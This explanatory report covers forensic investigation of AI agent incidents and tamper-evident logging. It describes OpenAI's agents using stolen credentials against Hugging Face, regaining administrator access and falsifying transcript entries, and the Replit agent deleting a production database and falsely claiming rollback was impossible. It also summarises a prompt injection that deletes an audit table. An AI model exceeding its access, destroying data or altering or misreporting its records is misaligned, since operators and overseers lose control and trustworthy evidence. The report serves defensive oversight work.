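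From this, the investigators estimated that agents in the set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, but that the transcripts captured only a little over 90% of it. Some of these agents' transcripts broke off early, and others lost a stretch when the agent's container restarted. A separate calculation put the loss from restarts at 3–4%, which is consistent with the gap between the two estimates.

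With 93 successes in a sample of 100, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 86% to 97%. The test also started from the board, so it could not detect agents that attacked Hugging Face without posting there, or messages exchanged elsewhere. OpenAI estimates that the board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication that passed through Artifactory, which the investigators find plausible but did not check closely. They also found agents sharing files through outside services. Comparing the transcripts with the 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recovered would provide an independent check on the transcripts, since OpenAI did not choose which actions appeared in that log.

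Even so, the test gave the investigators a number to put to OpenAI, which a general assurance would not have done, and OpenAI responded with four times as many transcripts. The larger set changed the findings. The team discovered only on the third visit that agents had interfered with the transcripts, and it could not work out how the larger joint projects fitted together until then.

Agents had falsified tool-call entries in about 7% of the transcripts. The falsified entries that the investigators noticed were small and obvious tests. The investigators found no later deletion of entries but could not rule it out, partly because OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had regained administrator access to the system that stored it. OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. This is hard to reconcile with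 the falsified transcript entries unless those logs are a separate record, which an outsider can't check.

### Reconstructing the times

Each transcript had an approximate start and end time but no times for the actions in between. OpenAI said it could not recover the missing times within the limits of time and computing power. This was a serious gap because the runs lasted days and influenced one another, and the investigators needed to know which agent had made a discovery first and which had copied it.

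The team estimated the missing times from clues inside the transcripts. An agent sometimes asked its computer for the date or received a web page stamped with the current time. The team used these moments as fixed points and counted steps to estimate when the actions between them happened. If an agent saw 10:00 at one step and 10:20 forty steps later, an action halfway between would get the time 10:10.

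To check the method, they hid known times one by one and tried to predict them from the others. Across about 139,000 trials, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the true time and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. Known times tend to cluster, so the test favoured times that were easier to estimate, and the team warns that estimates near the start or end of a transcript may be wrong by hours. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions, and the estimates for these were within a few minutes.

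The results agree well with OpenAI's own table of events. Both sources date the discovery of the exposed Hugging Face credentials to about 09:40 on 10 July, and the first successful commands on Hugging Face's servers to about 16:00 on 11 July. They differ on other details, such as the number of credentials found. OpenAI counts 14 working credentials, while Wijk and colleagues mention two. Having the harness record the time of each action would have taken very little work, and the investigators would not have had to build and test a substitute for those timestamps.

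### AI as the investigator's reader

The three investigators could not read all 1,300 long transcripts in six days, so they gave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed sub-agents of their own. This used about $400,000 of computing credit that OpenAI provided for free. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the team had trouble reading even the summaries.

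The analysis contained errors that took a while to find. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for falsified entries missed some, including those of the agent that had founded the message board.

The analysing model also tended to accept the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the analysis did not clearly say that this was deceptive. The team asked a second analysis agent to review the episode. That agent suggested the first might have overstated the concern, since other agents on the board had approved the change. Wijk describes the analysis as "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

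GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models under investigation and accounted for about 5% of the agents involved. The team saw no sign that it lied in its analysis, but was not confident that they would have noticed. An operator can reduce the risk of a deceptive analysis by using a model from a different developer, though that model could still make ordinary mistakes.

The investigators still think that AI gave them a far better understanding than they could have reached without it in the time they had. That is believable, and Hugging Face's experience supports it. It makes sense to use AI to find passages worth reading, and then have a person confirm each important finding in the original record. The team tried to do this, but it could see the transcripts only in OpenAI's offices and wrote parts of the report elsewhere. In several footnotes, it acknowledges that it added an anecdote off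 site and could not go back to confirm a detail.

### The dispute over scope and redactions

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July and to seven agreed questions, such as which models were involved and whether agents had concealed their actions. These limits excluded the message boards that agents had used in training since May, the agents' compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure on 19 July, and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and response. Nearly everything the team examined dated from 7 July or later. The team saw one transcript from before Artifactory was replaced, and it had to rely on OpenAI's word that there were no other critical steps in the days before the new tests.

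The team could describe the general scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the published report. OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations from the models' raw reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and the team paraphrased some of the rest. The team also could not run the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had recently asked for much broader access, with outside experts able to run the models involved and analyse their training data to find out where the behaviour came from.

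Buck Shlegeris, head of Redwood Research, told reporters that the investigation had covered only a small part of what happened and "arguably not even the most important parts". He thinks the later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure is more useful for judging how severe the incident was and whether OpenAI is fixing the problem. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee now at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, said that nuclear and aviation companies also protect their intellectual property and still give outsiders access to their systems. OpenAI replied that it had invited the researchers in and supported publication, and that the collaboration set an important precedent.

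The investigators are more positive than their critics. They found OpenAI's staff forthcoming, noted that the company had twice invited them back to fill gaps in the data, and called the exercise an excellent precedent. They took no payment apart from the computing credit. They also acknowledge a conflict of interest. They did not want to discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators, and this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

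Their report says at the start that OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions, except where the text notes it. Readers have to take this on trust, but it comes from people who saw the removed material, so it is more credible than the same assurance from OpenAI would be. The statement covers only what OpenAI cut from the report. The public has OpenAI's account of the events of 19 July, when agents had administrator access to OpenAI's own systems, but no independent account from this team.

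## Could the agent alter or omit the records, and what prevents it?

The falsified tool-call entries in OpenAI's transcripts were small, but they show that an agent can alter the record an investigator will later rely on. An agent may also remove records without intending to deceive anyone, for example by deleting a log along with other old files when told to free disk space. The operator should therefore check what the agent is able to do to each record, whatever its reasons.

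A record can fail in four ways. Suppose the invoice agent has paid €4,800 into the wrong account. Something may later change the logged amount to €480 or delete the entry. The entry may also have been false from the start, perhaps because the harness copied the supplier's name from the model's output while the money went to somebody else. Or the payment may have taken a route that nobody was logging, so no entry was ever written. Most techniques for protecting logs deal with changes and deletions. They preserve false entries along with true ones, and they cannot recover an event that no component logged.

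### Which records are independent of the agent?

An operator can sort its records by whether anything the agent controls, or could gain control of, writes them or carries their content. Potential control matters because agents can gain access nobody meant to give them, as OpenAI's agents did when they gained administrator control of a package store. Surapani and colleagues point out that if an agent can alter its records, an attacker who takes it over could use it to erase the evidence of the takeover. They report that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has called for logs that agent systems cannot tamper with.

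| Record | What writes it | What the agent can influence | Independent of the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own account | The model | Everything | No |
| Harness transcript | The harness, often on the agent's machine | All model output, and the file itself if the agent's commands can write to it | Usually not |
| Gateway log | The gateway | The arguments and any stated reason | Yes for the decision, the rule and the time, if the gateway and its log are out of the agent's reach |
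| Destination-system log | The payment system or database | Free text such as a payment reference | Yes for the account, the amount and the status, if the agent has no administrator rights there |
| Network log | A router or the cloud host | Where it connects and how much it sends | Yes for the fact of a connection, if the recording happens outside the agent's machine |

The agent can usually alter the harness transcript, because the harness and the agent's commands tend to run on the same machine, often under the same account. File-access rules like those Pirch and colleagues tested don't solve this, because a transcript they protect is only as safe as the code that handles email from strangers. The transcript is still the most detailed record the operator has, so it makes sense to copy each entry to another system as soon as the harness writes it.

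The gateway log and the destination system's log are only partly independent of the agent, because some of their fields contain text the model wrote. For example, a gateway entry is good evidence that the agent asked to pay account 90417. But if the entry also includes the reason "supplier has changed banks", the model wrote that reason, and storing it in the gateway's log doesn't make it more reliable.

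If the agent's account can delete the table that holds a database's audit log, that log is no more independent than the transcript. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes an agent asked to summarise customer feedback. Text planted in the feedback leads the model to issue a database command that also deletes the audit log's table.

An operator can test whether the agent could alter the records. In a test environment, a staff member uses the agent's credentials, and any others stored on the same machine, to try to edit and delete an entry in each log. If either attempt succeeds, the log fails the test until somebody changes the permissions.

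### What the Replit agent reported about its own actions

An agent can alter or omit anything in its own account of an incident, yet that account is often the first evidence an operator gets. The Replit deletion of July 2025 is a useful example because people later checked some of the agent's statements. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. According to SaaStr, the agent deleted a production database with 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles. It had kept changing code during a code freeze despite eleven warnings in capital letters.

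Fortune (2025) reported that when Lemkin questioned the agent, it admitted running commands without permission and said it had panicked after some database queries came back empty. It also told him that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, would not work.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the production database, so the agent's admission was correct in substance. Its statement about the rollback was false, and Lemkin recovered the data. Nobody can check its claim that it panicked, because no log would record panic. SaaStr's later account still gives panic, in quotation marks, as the reason for the destructive commands, which shows how easily an agent's explanation can become part of the operator's findings.

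The false statement about recovery was the most dangerous one, because SaaStr says it nearly prevented the company from getting its data back. SaaStr calls the statement deception, but also notes that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, so it may have been a confident guess. A saved copy of the model's context would help to distinguish between the two, because a guess would be less likely if the context contained the correct recovery instructions.

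Lemkin told Fortune that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's statement instead of relying on it. For an operator, that means asking the database host whether a backup exists before accepting an agent's claim that the data is gone.

According to Replit's documentation, as quoted by the technology publication The Stack, a rollback also reverts the "AI conversation context". An operator that restored its database this way could therefore unintentionally remove the conversation an investigator needs. Lemkin had posted about the experiment on social media as it happened, so a partial account existed elsewhere. An operator should export the transcript and logs before it restores anything.

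### Separate permissions and write-once storage

The simplest protection is to deny the agent's account access to the log storage. The operator creates one account that can add entries but not change or delete them, and gives it to a logging service on another machine. Investigators get a different account that can only read. The agent gets neither. The harness sends each entry to the logging service as the event happens and can't retract it. If an attacker takes over the agent at noon, the attacker may be able to send false entries from then on, but can't change or delete the morning's entries.

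In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for checking agents' actions, the machine that runs the agent holds no keys or rules. A separate system decides whether to allow each tool call and logs every decision.

Separate permissions still leave the logs exposed to anyone with an administrator's password, including an agent that finds one. Write-once storage solves this by blocking anyone from overwriting or deleting a file until a date the operator has set. For logs that a company may have to produce as evidence, AWS recommends Object Lock in its strict "compliance" mode, in which even the account's top administrator can't remove a file early. AWS also lists it as a common mistake to store logs without any integrity check in a place where somebody can change them.

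Write-once storage protects a record only after it arrives. If a harness collects entries for ten minutes before uploading them, the agent could change them during that time. Sending each entry immediately creates more network traffic, but the traffic is small for payments and deletions.

### How a hash chain reveals a change

Sometimes an operator has to show that nobody has changed a log, for instance to a supplier that doubts its word. A hash chain makes this possible. It uses a hash function, the kind of calculation that produces a digital fingerprint. In a chain, the fingerprint of each entry depends on the entry and on the fingerprint before it:

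```
h_i = H(h_{i-1} || r_i)
```

Here r_i is entry number i, H is the hash function, h_{i-1} is the previous fingerprint, and the two bars mean joining the two pieces of data before hashing them. The chain starts from a fixed value, h_0.

Real fingerprints are too long to work out by hand, so this example uses a toy function that multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the payment amount, and keeps the last three digits. The chain starts at 100 and covers three payments.

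| Entry | Amount | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €250 | 7 × 100 + 250 = 950 | 950 |
| 2 | €4,800 | 7 × 950 + 4,800 = 11,450 | 450 |
| 3 | €90 | 7 × 450 + 90 = 3,240 | 240 |

Suppose an intruder changes the second payment to €480. Anyone who repeats the calculation gets 7 × 950 + 480 = 7,130, so the fingerprint should be 130, but the log contains 450. If the intruder replaces 450 with 130, the mismatch moves to the third entry, where the calculation now gives 000 but the log contains 240. Deleting the second entry also causes a mismatch, because the third entry would then follow 950 and its fingerprint would have to be 740 instead of 240.

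With the toy function, a payment of €5,800 would also give 450, so an intruder could substitute it without breaking the chain. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which are designed to prevent anyone from finding a second entry with the same fingerprint.

*aiAuthZ* also includes a running number in each fingerprint. Its checking tool recalculates the chain from the start and reports where the first fault is and whether it is a missing number, a broken link or an altered entry. The fingerprints cover hashes of the confidential content instead of the content itself, so an operator can later erase personal data without breaking the chain or making the erasure look like tampering.

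The toy example shows two weaknesses of a chain. An intruder who changes the second payment can recalculate every later fingerprint, leaving a consistent chain that ends in 000. The intruder can also remove the third payment, leaving a shorter but equally consistent chain that ends in 450. Only someone who had kept a note of the original final fingerprint, 240, could detect either change.

*Agent Flight Recorder* reports tests of a plain hash chain on a log of 10,000 events, with entries edited or deleted at ten positions. The chain revealed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. In both cases it missed changes to the last event, which has no later entry to check it. The last entries deserve particular protection, since an agent that causes damage and then tampers with the log will often have the most reason to remove the most recent ones.

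### Signatures, and keys that cannot re-sign the past

Anyone can calculate a hash, so a hash chain alone doesn't show who wrote the log. To show that, the logging service adds a digital signature to each entry using a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature, but producing one requires the private key. If an intruder rewrites the log without that key, the changed entries will either have no signature or have one that fails the check.

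Nian and colleagues grade logs on four levels: no protection, append-only storage, hash chains and signatures. Asking a vendor which level its logs reach is a useful first question, but the scale does not account for who can reach the signing key. The independence test therefore applies to keys as well as logs. A log whose key is stored in a file on the agent's machine would reach the top level, even though an agent that could read the file could sign any record.

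The same paper warns against signing too late. If an operator discovers an incident on Thursday and signs its logs on Friday, the signature shows only that nobody has changed the logs since Friday, and they could have been changed before then.

A thief could use a stolen key to re-sign old entries. Cryptographers solved this by changing the key after each entry. The logging service seals the first entry with key K_1, calculates K_2 = H(K_1), erases K_1, and seals the second entry with K_2. An intruder who breaks in at entry 500 finds K_500 and can forge entries from there on. But because H can't be reversed, the intruder can't calculate K_499 and so can't alter earlier entries without detection.

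Whoever checks the log needs K_1, from which they can calculate all the later keys, so they could also forge the whole log. The operator should therefore give K_1 to someone outside the team that runs the agent, such as an external auditor, or use a public-key variant, which anyone can check without a secret.

*Agent Flight Recorder* adopts a limit that Schneier and Kelsey set out in 1999. Once an intruder fully controls the machine that writes the log, no technique can guarantee that new entries are true, and it can only protect those already written. The time of the takeover is therefore one of the most important facts in an investigation, because an investigator can trust the entries written before it but needs another source to support the later ones.

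Many operators already have access to the protection described in AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity*, which covers logs of activity in a customer's cloud account. Every hour, AWS creates a digest file with a hash of each log file from that hour and the signature of the previous digest. It signs the digest with its own private key. An agent with wide powers in the customer's account might delete log files, but it couldn't forge a digest to hide the deletion.

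The digests can also show that AWS delivered no log files in a given period, so an investigator can tell whether logs were deleted or never delivered. AWS stores the digests in the same storage area as the logs but in a separate folder, on which the customer should set stricter permissions. Turning the feature on creates the digests but does not check them, so a customer that never runs the check would not find out about a deletion.

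### Publishing the latest hash

The operator can detect a rewritten chain or a missing ending by regularly giving the latest fingerprint to an outside party, which engineers call anchoring. If the operator had sent 240 to its auditor at six o'clock, a log that ended in 000 or 450 would not match. The auditor would learn nothing about the payments, since nobody can work out the entries from a real fingerprint.

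Anchoring also protects against deception by the operator. A company could keep two versions of its log, one for its own use and one for a supplier's lawyers, each with an intact chain. In the tests for *Agent Flight Recorder*, checking a single log never revealed the second version, but comparing it with the published fingerprints did so at all ten positions tested.

Publishing a fingerprint for every entry would be wasteful, so the system groups entries into batches, typically of 100. It builds a Merkle tree from each batch by hashing the entries in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until one value is left. The operator publishes a fingerprint based on this value and the previous batch's value. The operator can later prove that a payment was in the batch by revealing only that payment and seven hashes, so a supplier in a dispute could check its own payment without seeing anyone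 else's.

The outside party can be a timestamping service, a public log that only accepts additions, a blockchain, or an auditor who receives an email. *Agent Flight Recorder* uses a blockchain and argues that the alternatives all require the parties to agree beforehand on whom to trust. Not needing that agreement is an advantage between companies that have never dealt with each other. But the paper considers hash chains and write-once storage sufficient for internal audits, and it accepts that a timestamping service or a public log may be cheaper and simpler for two companies with an agreed auditor. Most operators probably belong in one of these last two groups.

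Entries written since the last fingerprint was published can still be altered or removed without detection. At one event per second, a batch of 10 leaves at most ten seconds of entries unprotected, and a batch of 1,000 leaves about 17 minutes. An invoice agent that makes 400 calls a day would take around six hours to fill a batch of 100, so a whole afternoon's entries could be removed. An agent that logs few events needs its fingerprints published at fixed times, such as every ten minutes. Someone also has to notice when a fingerprint is missing, because an operator that wanted to rewrite its log could delay the next one.

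The published fingerprint can't replace the log. If the operator loses every copy of the entries, the fingerprint still proves that a log existed, but it doesn't show what the log contained.

### Events that nobody logged, and entries that were never true

Even a signed, chained and anchored log can omit the event that matters. *Agent Flight Recorder* states that completeness is not one of its goals, since its system protects the events it receives and can't detect any others. Yuan and colleagues' tool, Aegis, intercepts tool calls inside the agent's own program and sends them to a gateway before they run, but it does not cover calls that reach a service by another path.

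Some gaps in audit records are deliberate. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) propose a system for agents that work across company boundaries, in which a signed hash chain records every allowed action. Their description of the chain does not include refused requests, so an operator that adopted the design would have to make sure another log recorded them.

The best defence against a missing event is to give the agent only one route to the systems it acts on. If the payment system accepts requests only from the gateway, and the agent holds no credential that works anywhere else, a payment can't easily bypass the gateway's log. The gateway should also write its entry before it forwards the call, and refuse the call if it can't write. A fault in the log then stops the agent. For payments and deletions, that is usually better than acting without a record, but an agent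 that only looks up opening hours could carry on.

A gateway can also add an entry every minute to confirm that it is running, even when the agent makes no calls. An investigator who finds an hour without entries then knows that the logging failed, rather than having to wonder whether the agent was idle.

Special hardware may eventually provide stronger assurance. Some processors can run a program in an isolated area and issue a signed statement identifying it. An outsider could then check that the gateway was running its published code and that nobody had switched off its logging. *Agent Flight Recorder* leaves this for future work and warns that a stolen hardware key would still defeat it.

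False entries need a different remedy, since a chain would preserve "user confirmed the payment" even if the user never did. The operator has to take each fact from the component that has direct evidence of it, such as the bank for whether the money left and the authorization server for whether it issued a grant. An entry that names the model is reliable only if somebody checked which model was running. In ATI's experiments, which simulated the companies on one computer, Nguyen and Husain replaced an agent's approved model with another. Without a check on the model, their system stopped none of these attempts, because the agent's key and certificate were still valid, and the log would have attributed the agent's actions to the original model. With the check, the system stopped all of them.

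### What the protections cost

Aegis checks each tool call against rules, signs the record and adds it to a hash chain. Yuan and colleagues sent 1,000 consecutive calls through it and found that this added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A user would not notice the delay, because a model typically takes between one and thirty seconds to respond. For an agent that makes 412 calls in a day, the total delay would be about three and a half seconds.

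They ran the test on a local installation, so the results don't include the network delay that a gateway in another data centre would add. Calls that need human approval are also much slower, since the agent waits up to five minutes for an answer. Nian and colleagues cite the Aegis results as evidence that auditable agents are practical. However, the two papers share authors, and Nian and colleagues acknowledge that independent replication would strengthen the case.

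Most of the delay in Aegis probably comes from sending the call to the gateway and checking it. *Agent Flight Recorder* gives a better idea of what the record-keeping costs:

| Measure | Plain log | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Median time per event | 20 microseconds | 48 microseconds |
| Storage per event | 272 bytes | 512 bytes |
| Publishing fingerprints for 100,000 events, in batches of 100 | None | $2.30 |

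At 512 bytes each, 100,000 events take up about 51 megabytes. The hash chain accounts for nearly all the extra time. About one event in a hundred took much longer, around 30 milliseconds, because the system was preparing a fingerprint for publication. A live system could do that in the background.

The $2.30 publication cost is for a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum. The developers estimate that the same job would cost $6,885 on Ethereum itself. They calculated both figures from the computing work they measured and from assumed fees, which fluctuate. The test events came from a generator that imitates an agent, though a replay of 38 events from a real coding agent showed a similar pattern. The developers didn't test a timestamping service or a simple signed digest, so it's unclear from their results whether the blockchain is worth its cost compared with those.

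These figures exclude the staff time needed to manage keys, run the checks and follow up the faults they find. That work is likely to cost an operator far more than the computing.

### Reconciling independent records

An operator can find many missing and false entries by reconciliation, matching independently kept records of the same events to see what one of them lacks. Suppose the gateway logged 412 calls from the invoice agent on one day, but the harness transcript contains only 409. The payment system shows 61 writes under the agent's account, but the gateway allowed only 60 payment calls.

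If all 409 calls in the transcript match entries at the gateway, three calls reached the gateway but are missing from the transcript. The harness may have repeated three calls after a time-out without recording the repeats. It may have crashed before saving its last entries, as happened with some of OpenAI's transcripts when containers restarted. Another program may have used the agent's credential, or the agent may have removed the entries. The gateway's fields help distinguish these causes. Three calls in the last seconds before a restart suggest a crash, but calls spread over the day and all about the same supplier need further investigation.

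The extra write is more urgent because money may have moved without any check, but the cause may be innocent. One allowed call may have produced two writes, such as a payment and a bank fee. The payment may have been in a queue since the previous evening, or a clerk may have used the agent's account to correct an error. The investigator should first look for a call identifier in the payment system's entry. If the identifier belongs to a call that already has its own write, the system probably processed one request twice. If there is no identifier, or the gateway has no entry for it, either the gateway lost a record or the payment bypassed the gateway. A network log showing where the request came from may then show which happened.

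| Gap | What it means | Where to look next |
|---|---|---|
| In the gateway log, missing from the transcript | The transcript is incomplete, or something else used the agent's credential | Attempt numbers, restart times, the token and address behind each call |
| In the transcript, missing from the gateway log | The harness never sent the call, the call took another route, or the entry is false | The destination system and the network log |
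| Written in the payment system, not allowed at the gateway | A duplicate, a delayed payment, another user, a lost entry or a way round the gateway | The call identifier, then the network log |
| Allowed at the gateway, not written in the payment system | The payment failed or is still waiting, or somebody deleted its entry | The payment system's reply and the bank statement |

The operator should match individual entries by their identifiers and use totals only as a quick first check, because totals alone can mislead. The figures of 412 and 409 would also arise if 407 calls matched, five appeared only at the gateway and two appeared only in the transcript. Subtracting one total from the other would give a difference of three and hide the two transcript-only calls, which may be the most important ones to investigate. Even if both totals were 60, one missing payment and one unauthorised payment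 could cancel out.

Matching entries should then agree on the details. If the gateway logged an allowed payment of €480 and the payment system logged €4,800 sent under the same identifier, neither log is missing the payment, but either one of the amounts is false or something changed the request on the way. The comparison should allow for small differences in time, because two computers' clocks rarely agree exactly and a call made just before midnight may appear under different dates.

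Agreement between two records proves little if both depend on the same source. With a tool like Aegis, a component inside the agent's program reports each call to the gateway. A call that avoids that component will be missing from the gateway's log. It may well be missing from the transcript too, in which case the two records will agree despite the omission. The payment system's log is a better comparison because it doesn't depend on anything in the agent's program to report the event. A dashboard that draws its figures from the transcript can't independently confirm the transcript.

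An operator that runs the comparison every day will learn how many gaps are normal. If the harness repeats two or three calls on most days, three unmatched calls are unremarkable, provided that somebody has confirmed at least once that the repeats cause the gaps. Daily checks also find a gap while the other companies involved still have their records, some of which they keep for only 30 days.

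## How does an auditor decide whether the records can be relied on?

An operator that reconciles its logs every day may trust them, but an insurer, a supplier or a court needs its own reasons to trust them. Financial auditors face the same problem when a company gives them its own books, and they follow written standards to deal with it. For companies listed in the United States, the standard is AS 1105, from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Many other countries use or adapt its international counterpart, ISA 500. Both standards cover audits of financial statements, so an operator investigating an incident doesn't have to follow them, but most of their reasoning also applies to an agent's records.

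### Enough evidence, about the right thing

Under both standards, an auditor needs evidence that is sufficient and appropriate. Sufficiency refers to the quantity of evidence, and an auditor needs more when the question is riskier and less when the evidence is better. Under AS 1105, however, more evidence of the same type can't make up for poor quality. If the invoice agent could edit its own transcripts, five hundred transcripts showing correct payments are hardly better evidence than ten. One confirmation from the bank can settle whether the €4,800 left the account.

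Appropriate evidence is both relevant and reliable. Relevant evidence bears on the particular claim being checked. An approval record is relevant to whether somebody agreed to a payment, but not to whether the money moved. Relevance also depends on timing, since a screenshot of the agent's permissions on Friday may be weak evidence of what they were on Wednesday.

The direction of a test also affects its relevance. To find false entries in a log, an auditor picks payments from the log and looks for them in the bank's records. To find payments missing from the log, the auditor has to start with the bank's records and look for each payment in the log. The investigators at OpenAI worked in the second direction when they sampled 100 messages from the message board and searched the transcripts for each one.

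### Which sources deserve more weight

The standards give several rules of thumb about reliability. ISA 500 calls them generalisations with exceptions, and exceptions are easy to find for agents.

| Rule | Stronger evidence | Weaker evidence | Where the rule can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer a knowledgeable source outside the company | The bank's confirmation of a payment | The harness transcript | The bank doesn't know whether the invoice was genuine |
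| Prefer evidence the auditor obtains directly | A search the auditor runs in the payment system | A spreadsheet the operator emails | A search today may show today's data, not June's |
| Prefer originals | The log file as the gateway wrote it | A screenshot or a merged timeline | An original from a machine under an attacker's control may be false |
| Prefer internal records under effective controls | A log the agent has no permission to change | A log in the agent's working folder | The controls must have worked on the day of the incident |

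Under AS 1105, an auditor also can't conclude that a control works based only on answers from the company's staff. The same limit should apply to an agent's answers about its own behaviour.

When two sources conflict, AS 1105 requires the auditor to do the work needed to resolve the conflict and to consider how it affects the rest of the audit. If a transcript gives the wrong amount for one payment, the investigator should correct the figure and also ask what else in that transcript might be wrong.

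### Testing what the operator supplies

Most of an agent's records come from the operator, whose conduct may be in question. Under AS 1105, an auditor who uses information produced by the company must test either its accuracy and completeness or the company's controls over them. The auditor must also judge whether it is precise and detailed enough for the purpose. A tool log without amounts could be accurate and complete but lack the detail needed to find a mistaken payment.

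Some records come from outside but pass through the operator's hands, such as a supplier's invoice or a bank statement downloaded as a spreadsheet. An amendment to AS 1105, which applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, covers such records when they are electronic. The auditor has to understand where the information came from and how the company received, stored and processed it, then test either whether the company modified it or the controls that should have prevented or tracked changes. For the invoice agent, that means comparing the operator's stored invoice with the supplier's own copy, or checking who could write to the folder that held it.

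Sampling gives weaker assurance than people tend to expect. If an auditor picks 60 bank payments at random and finds all 60 in the agent's log, the log could still be missing up to about 5% of payments, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that figure to 1% takes a sample of about 300 payments with none missing. Software can match every payment to the log by its identifier, so an operator should reserve sampling for questions that need a person's judgement, such as whether an approval screen displayed the receiving account.

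Records can mislead even when nobody has tampered with them. *Hearsay* (2026), a study of the records that coding agents' harnesses write, examined 395 unaltered records and found that 33, or 8%, would mislead a reader. One harness, SWE-agent, produced 31 of the 33, and most of those were misleading because they left out tool calls. The 8% rate is therefore a poor guide to any other harness, and an operator has to test the one it uses.

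The researchers took one set of runs from an outdated index, which omitted ten SWE-agent runs and included seven attempts that later ones had replaced. They found two misleading records in that set and four after correcting the list. An auditor should therefore ask where a list of runs came from before sampling from it.

In another experiment, the researchers inserted software that reported a failed program test as a pass, both to the model and in the record. The transcript was false but consistent, so an auditor could not have found the error by reading it. Comparing the transcript with a log of the programs' requests to the operating system revealed the false result in all 11 runs that contained one and raised no alarm in 14 normal runs. The experiment was small, but it is good support for the auditors' preference for independent sources.

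### What a SOC 2 report covers

An operator can't inspect every vendor's systems, so it will often receive a SOC 2 report instead, in which an independent accountant reports on the controls of a service provider, such as a cloud host or an agent platform. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants sets the criteria, which fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every report covers security, and the provider chooses which of the others to include. It can therefore leave out processing integrity, which concerns whether a system handles data completely, accurately and with authorisation. This is close to what someone investigating a wrong payment wants to know.

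A Type 1 report covers whether the vendor had suitably designed controls in place on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether those controls worked over a period, often six to twelve months, and lists the auditor's tests and any exceptions. For example, a vendor might require two people to approve any change to its logging settings. For a Type 1 report, the auditor would check that the rule existed and could work. For a Type 2 report, the auditor would also check a sample of the changes for both approvals. Only the Type 2 report is much use for deciding whether a log was reliable in June, and only if its period includes June. Vendors often cover later months with a "bridge letter", which is the vendor's own statement, not the auditor's.

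*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) describes a control that an auditor could test. An agent at a financial company applied policies on verifying customers' identities, and a new version of a policy could not take effect until a person had approved it. Each time the agent looked up a policy, the system recorded the document, a fingerprint of its version and the time. The paper treats the use of an outdated policy as a control failure under SOC 2, even when the old policy was stricter. Whether an auditor would agree depends on which controls the company had committed to, because each company designs its own controls under SOC 2.

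Many reports also include a list of complementary user entity controls, which customers tend to skip. These are steps the customer must take for the vendor's own controls to be effective. For an agent platform, they might include turning on detailed logging, protecting access keys and removing the accounts of people who leave. An operator that never turned on logging can be left without evidence even if the vendor's report shows no problems.

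The report may also exclude the vendor's own suppliers. Under the "carve-out" method, an agent platform can name its cloud host and model provider but leave their controls outside the audit. An operator would then need separate reports for those companies.

Even a recent report with no exceptions describes the vendor's controls in general. It can support an argument that the vendor's log is usually reliable, but the auditor probably never looked at the operator's own entries, so the investigator still has to test those.

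### The Auditable Agents framework

Accounting standards don't specify which fields an agent's log needs. Nian and colleagues take up that problem by turning the five questions they want an investigation to answer into a verdict with five parts:

```
V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)
```

Here s is the action, c is its context, ν is the finding of compliance or violation, r is the responsible component or chain of components, and σ is the record's protection against alteration. If any part is missing, the verdict is incomplete or untrustworthy.

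The framework has at least one measure for each part. As an example, suppose seven steps mattered in the run that paid €4,800 to the wrong account. The invoice agent handed the job to the payment agent, which made a payment call that the gateway blocked. The payment agent then opened the supplier's entry in the register, changed the account number and checked the change. It made a second payment call, and a person approved it. The operator's audit log did not cover the database connection the agent used to reach the register, so the log contains only four of the seven steps.

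| Measure | What it counts | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Action coverage rate | Relevant steps that appear in the record | 4 of 7, or 57% |
| Record fidelity | Average share of the necessary fields kept for each recorded step | (50% + 100% + 100% + 50%) / 4 = 75% |
| Lifecycle phase coverage | Phases of the run that the record shows | 4 of 5, or 80% |
| Gap burden | Size of the missing phases | 3 steps |
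| Policy decidability rate | Rules that the record can settle | 2 of 4, or 50% |
| Attribution completeness | Steps with a full chain back to whoever started them | 3 of 7, or 43% |
| Integrity strength | Protection against alteration, from 0 to 3 | 3 |

Fidelity is 75% because two entries lack half their fields. The hand-off entry is missing the wording of the request and the permissions that went with it, and the approval entry is missing the copy of the screen and the time it appeared. The hand-off entry's chain is also incomplete because it leaves out Maria, who started the task.

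The operator has four rules. Payments above €1,000 need approval, and this one had it. The receiving account must match the supplier register, and it did at the time of payment. The agent must not change a supplier's bank details, and the approver must see the receiving account before agreeing. An auditor can't tell from the log whether these last two rules were followed. The payment still looks proper, because the log shows that it met the first two rules and every entry carries a valid signature.

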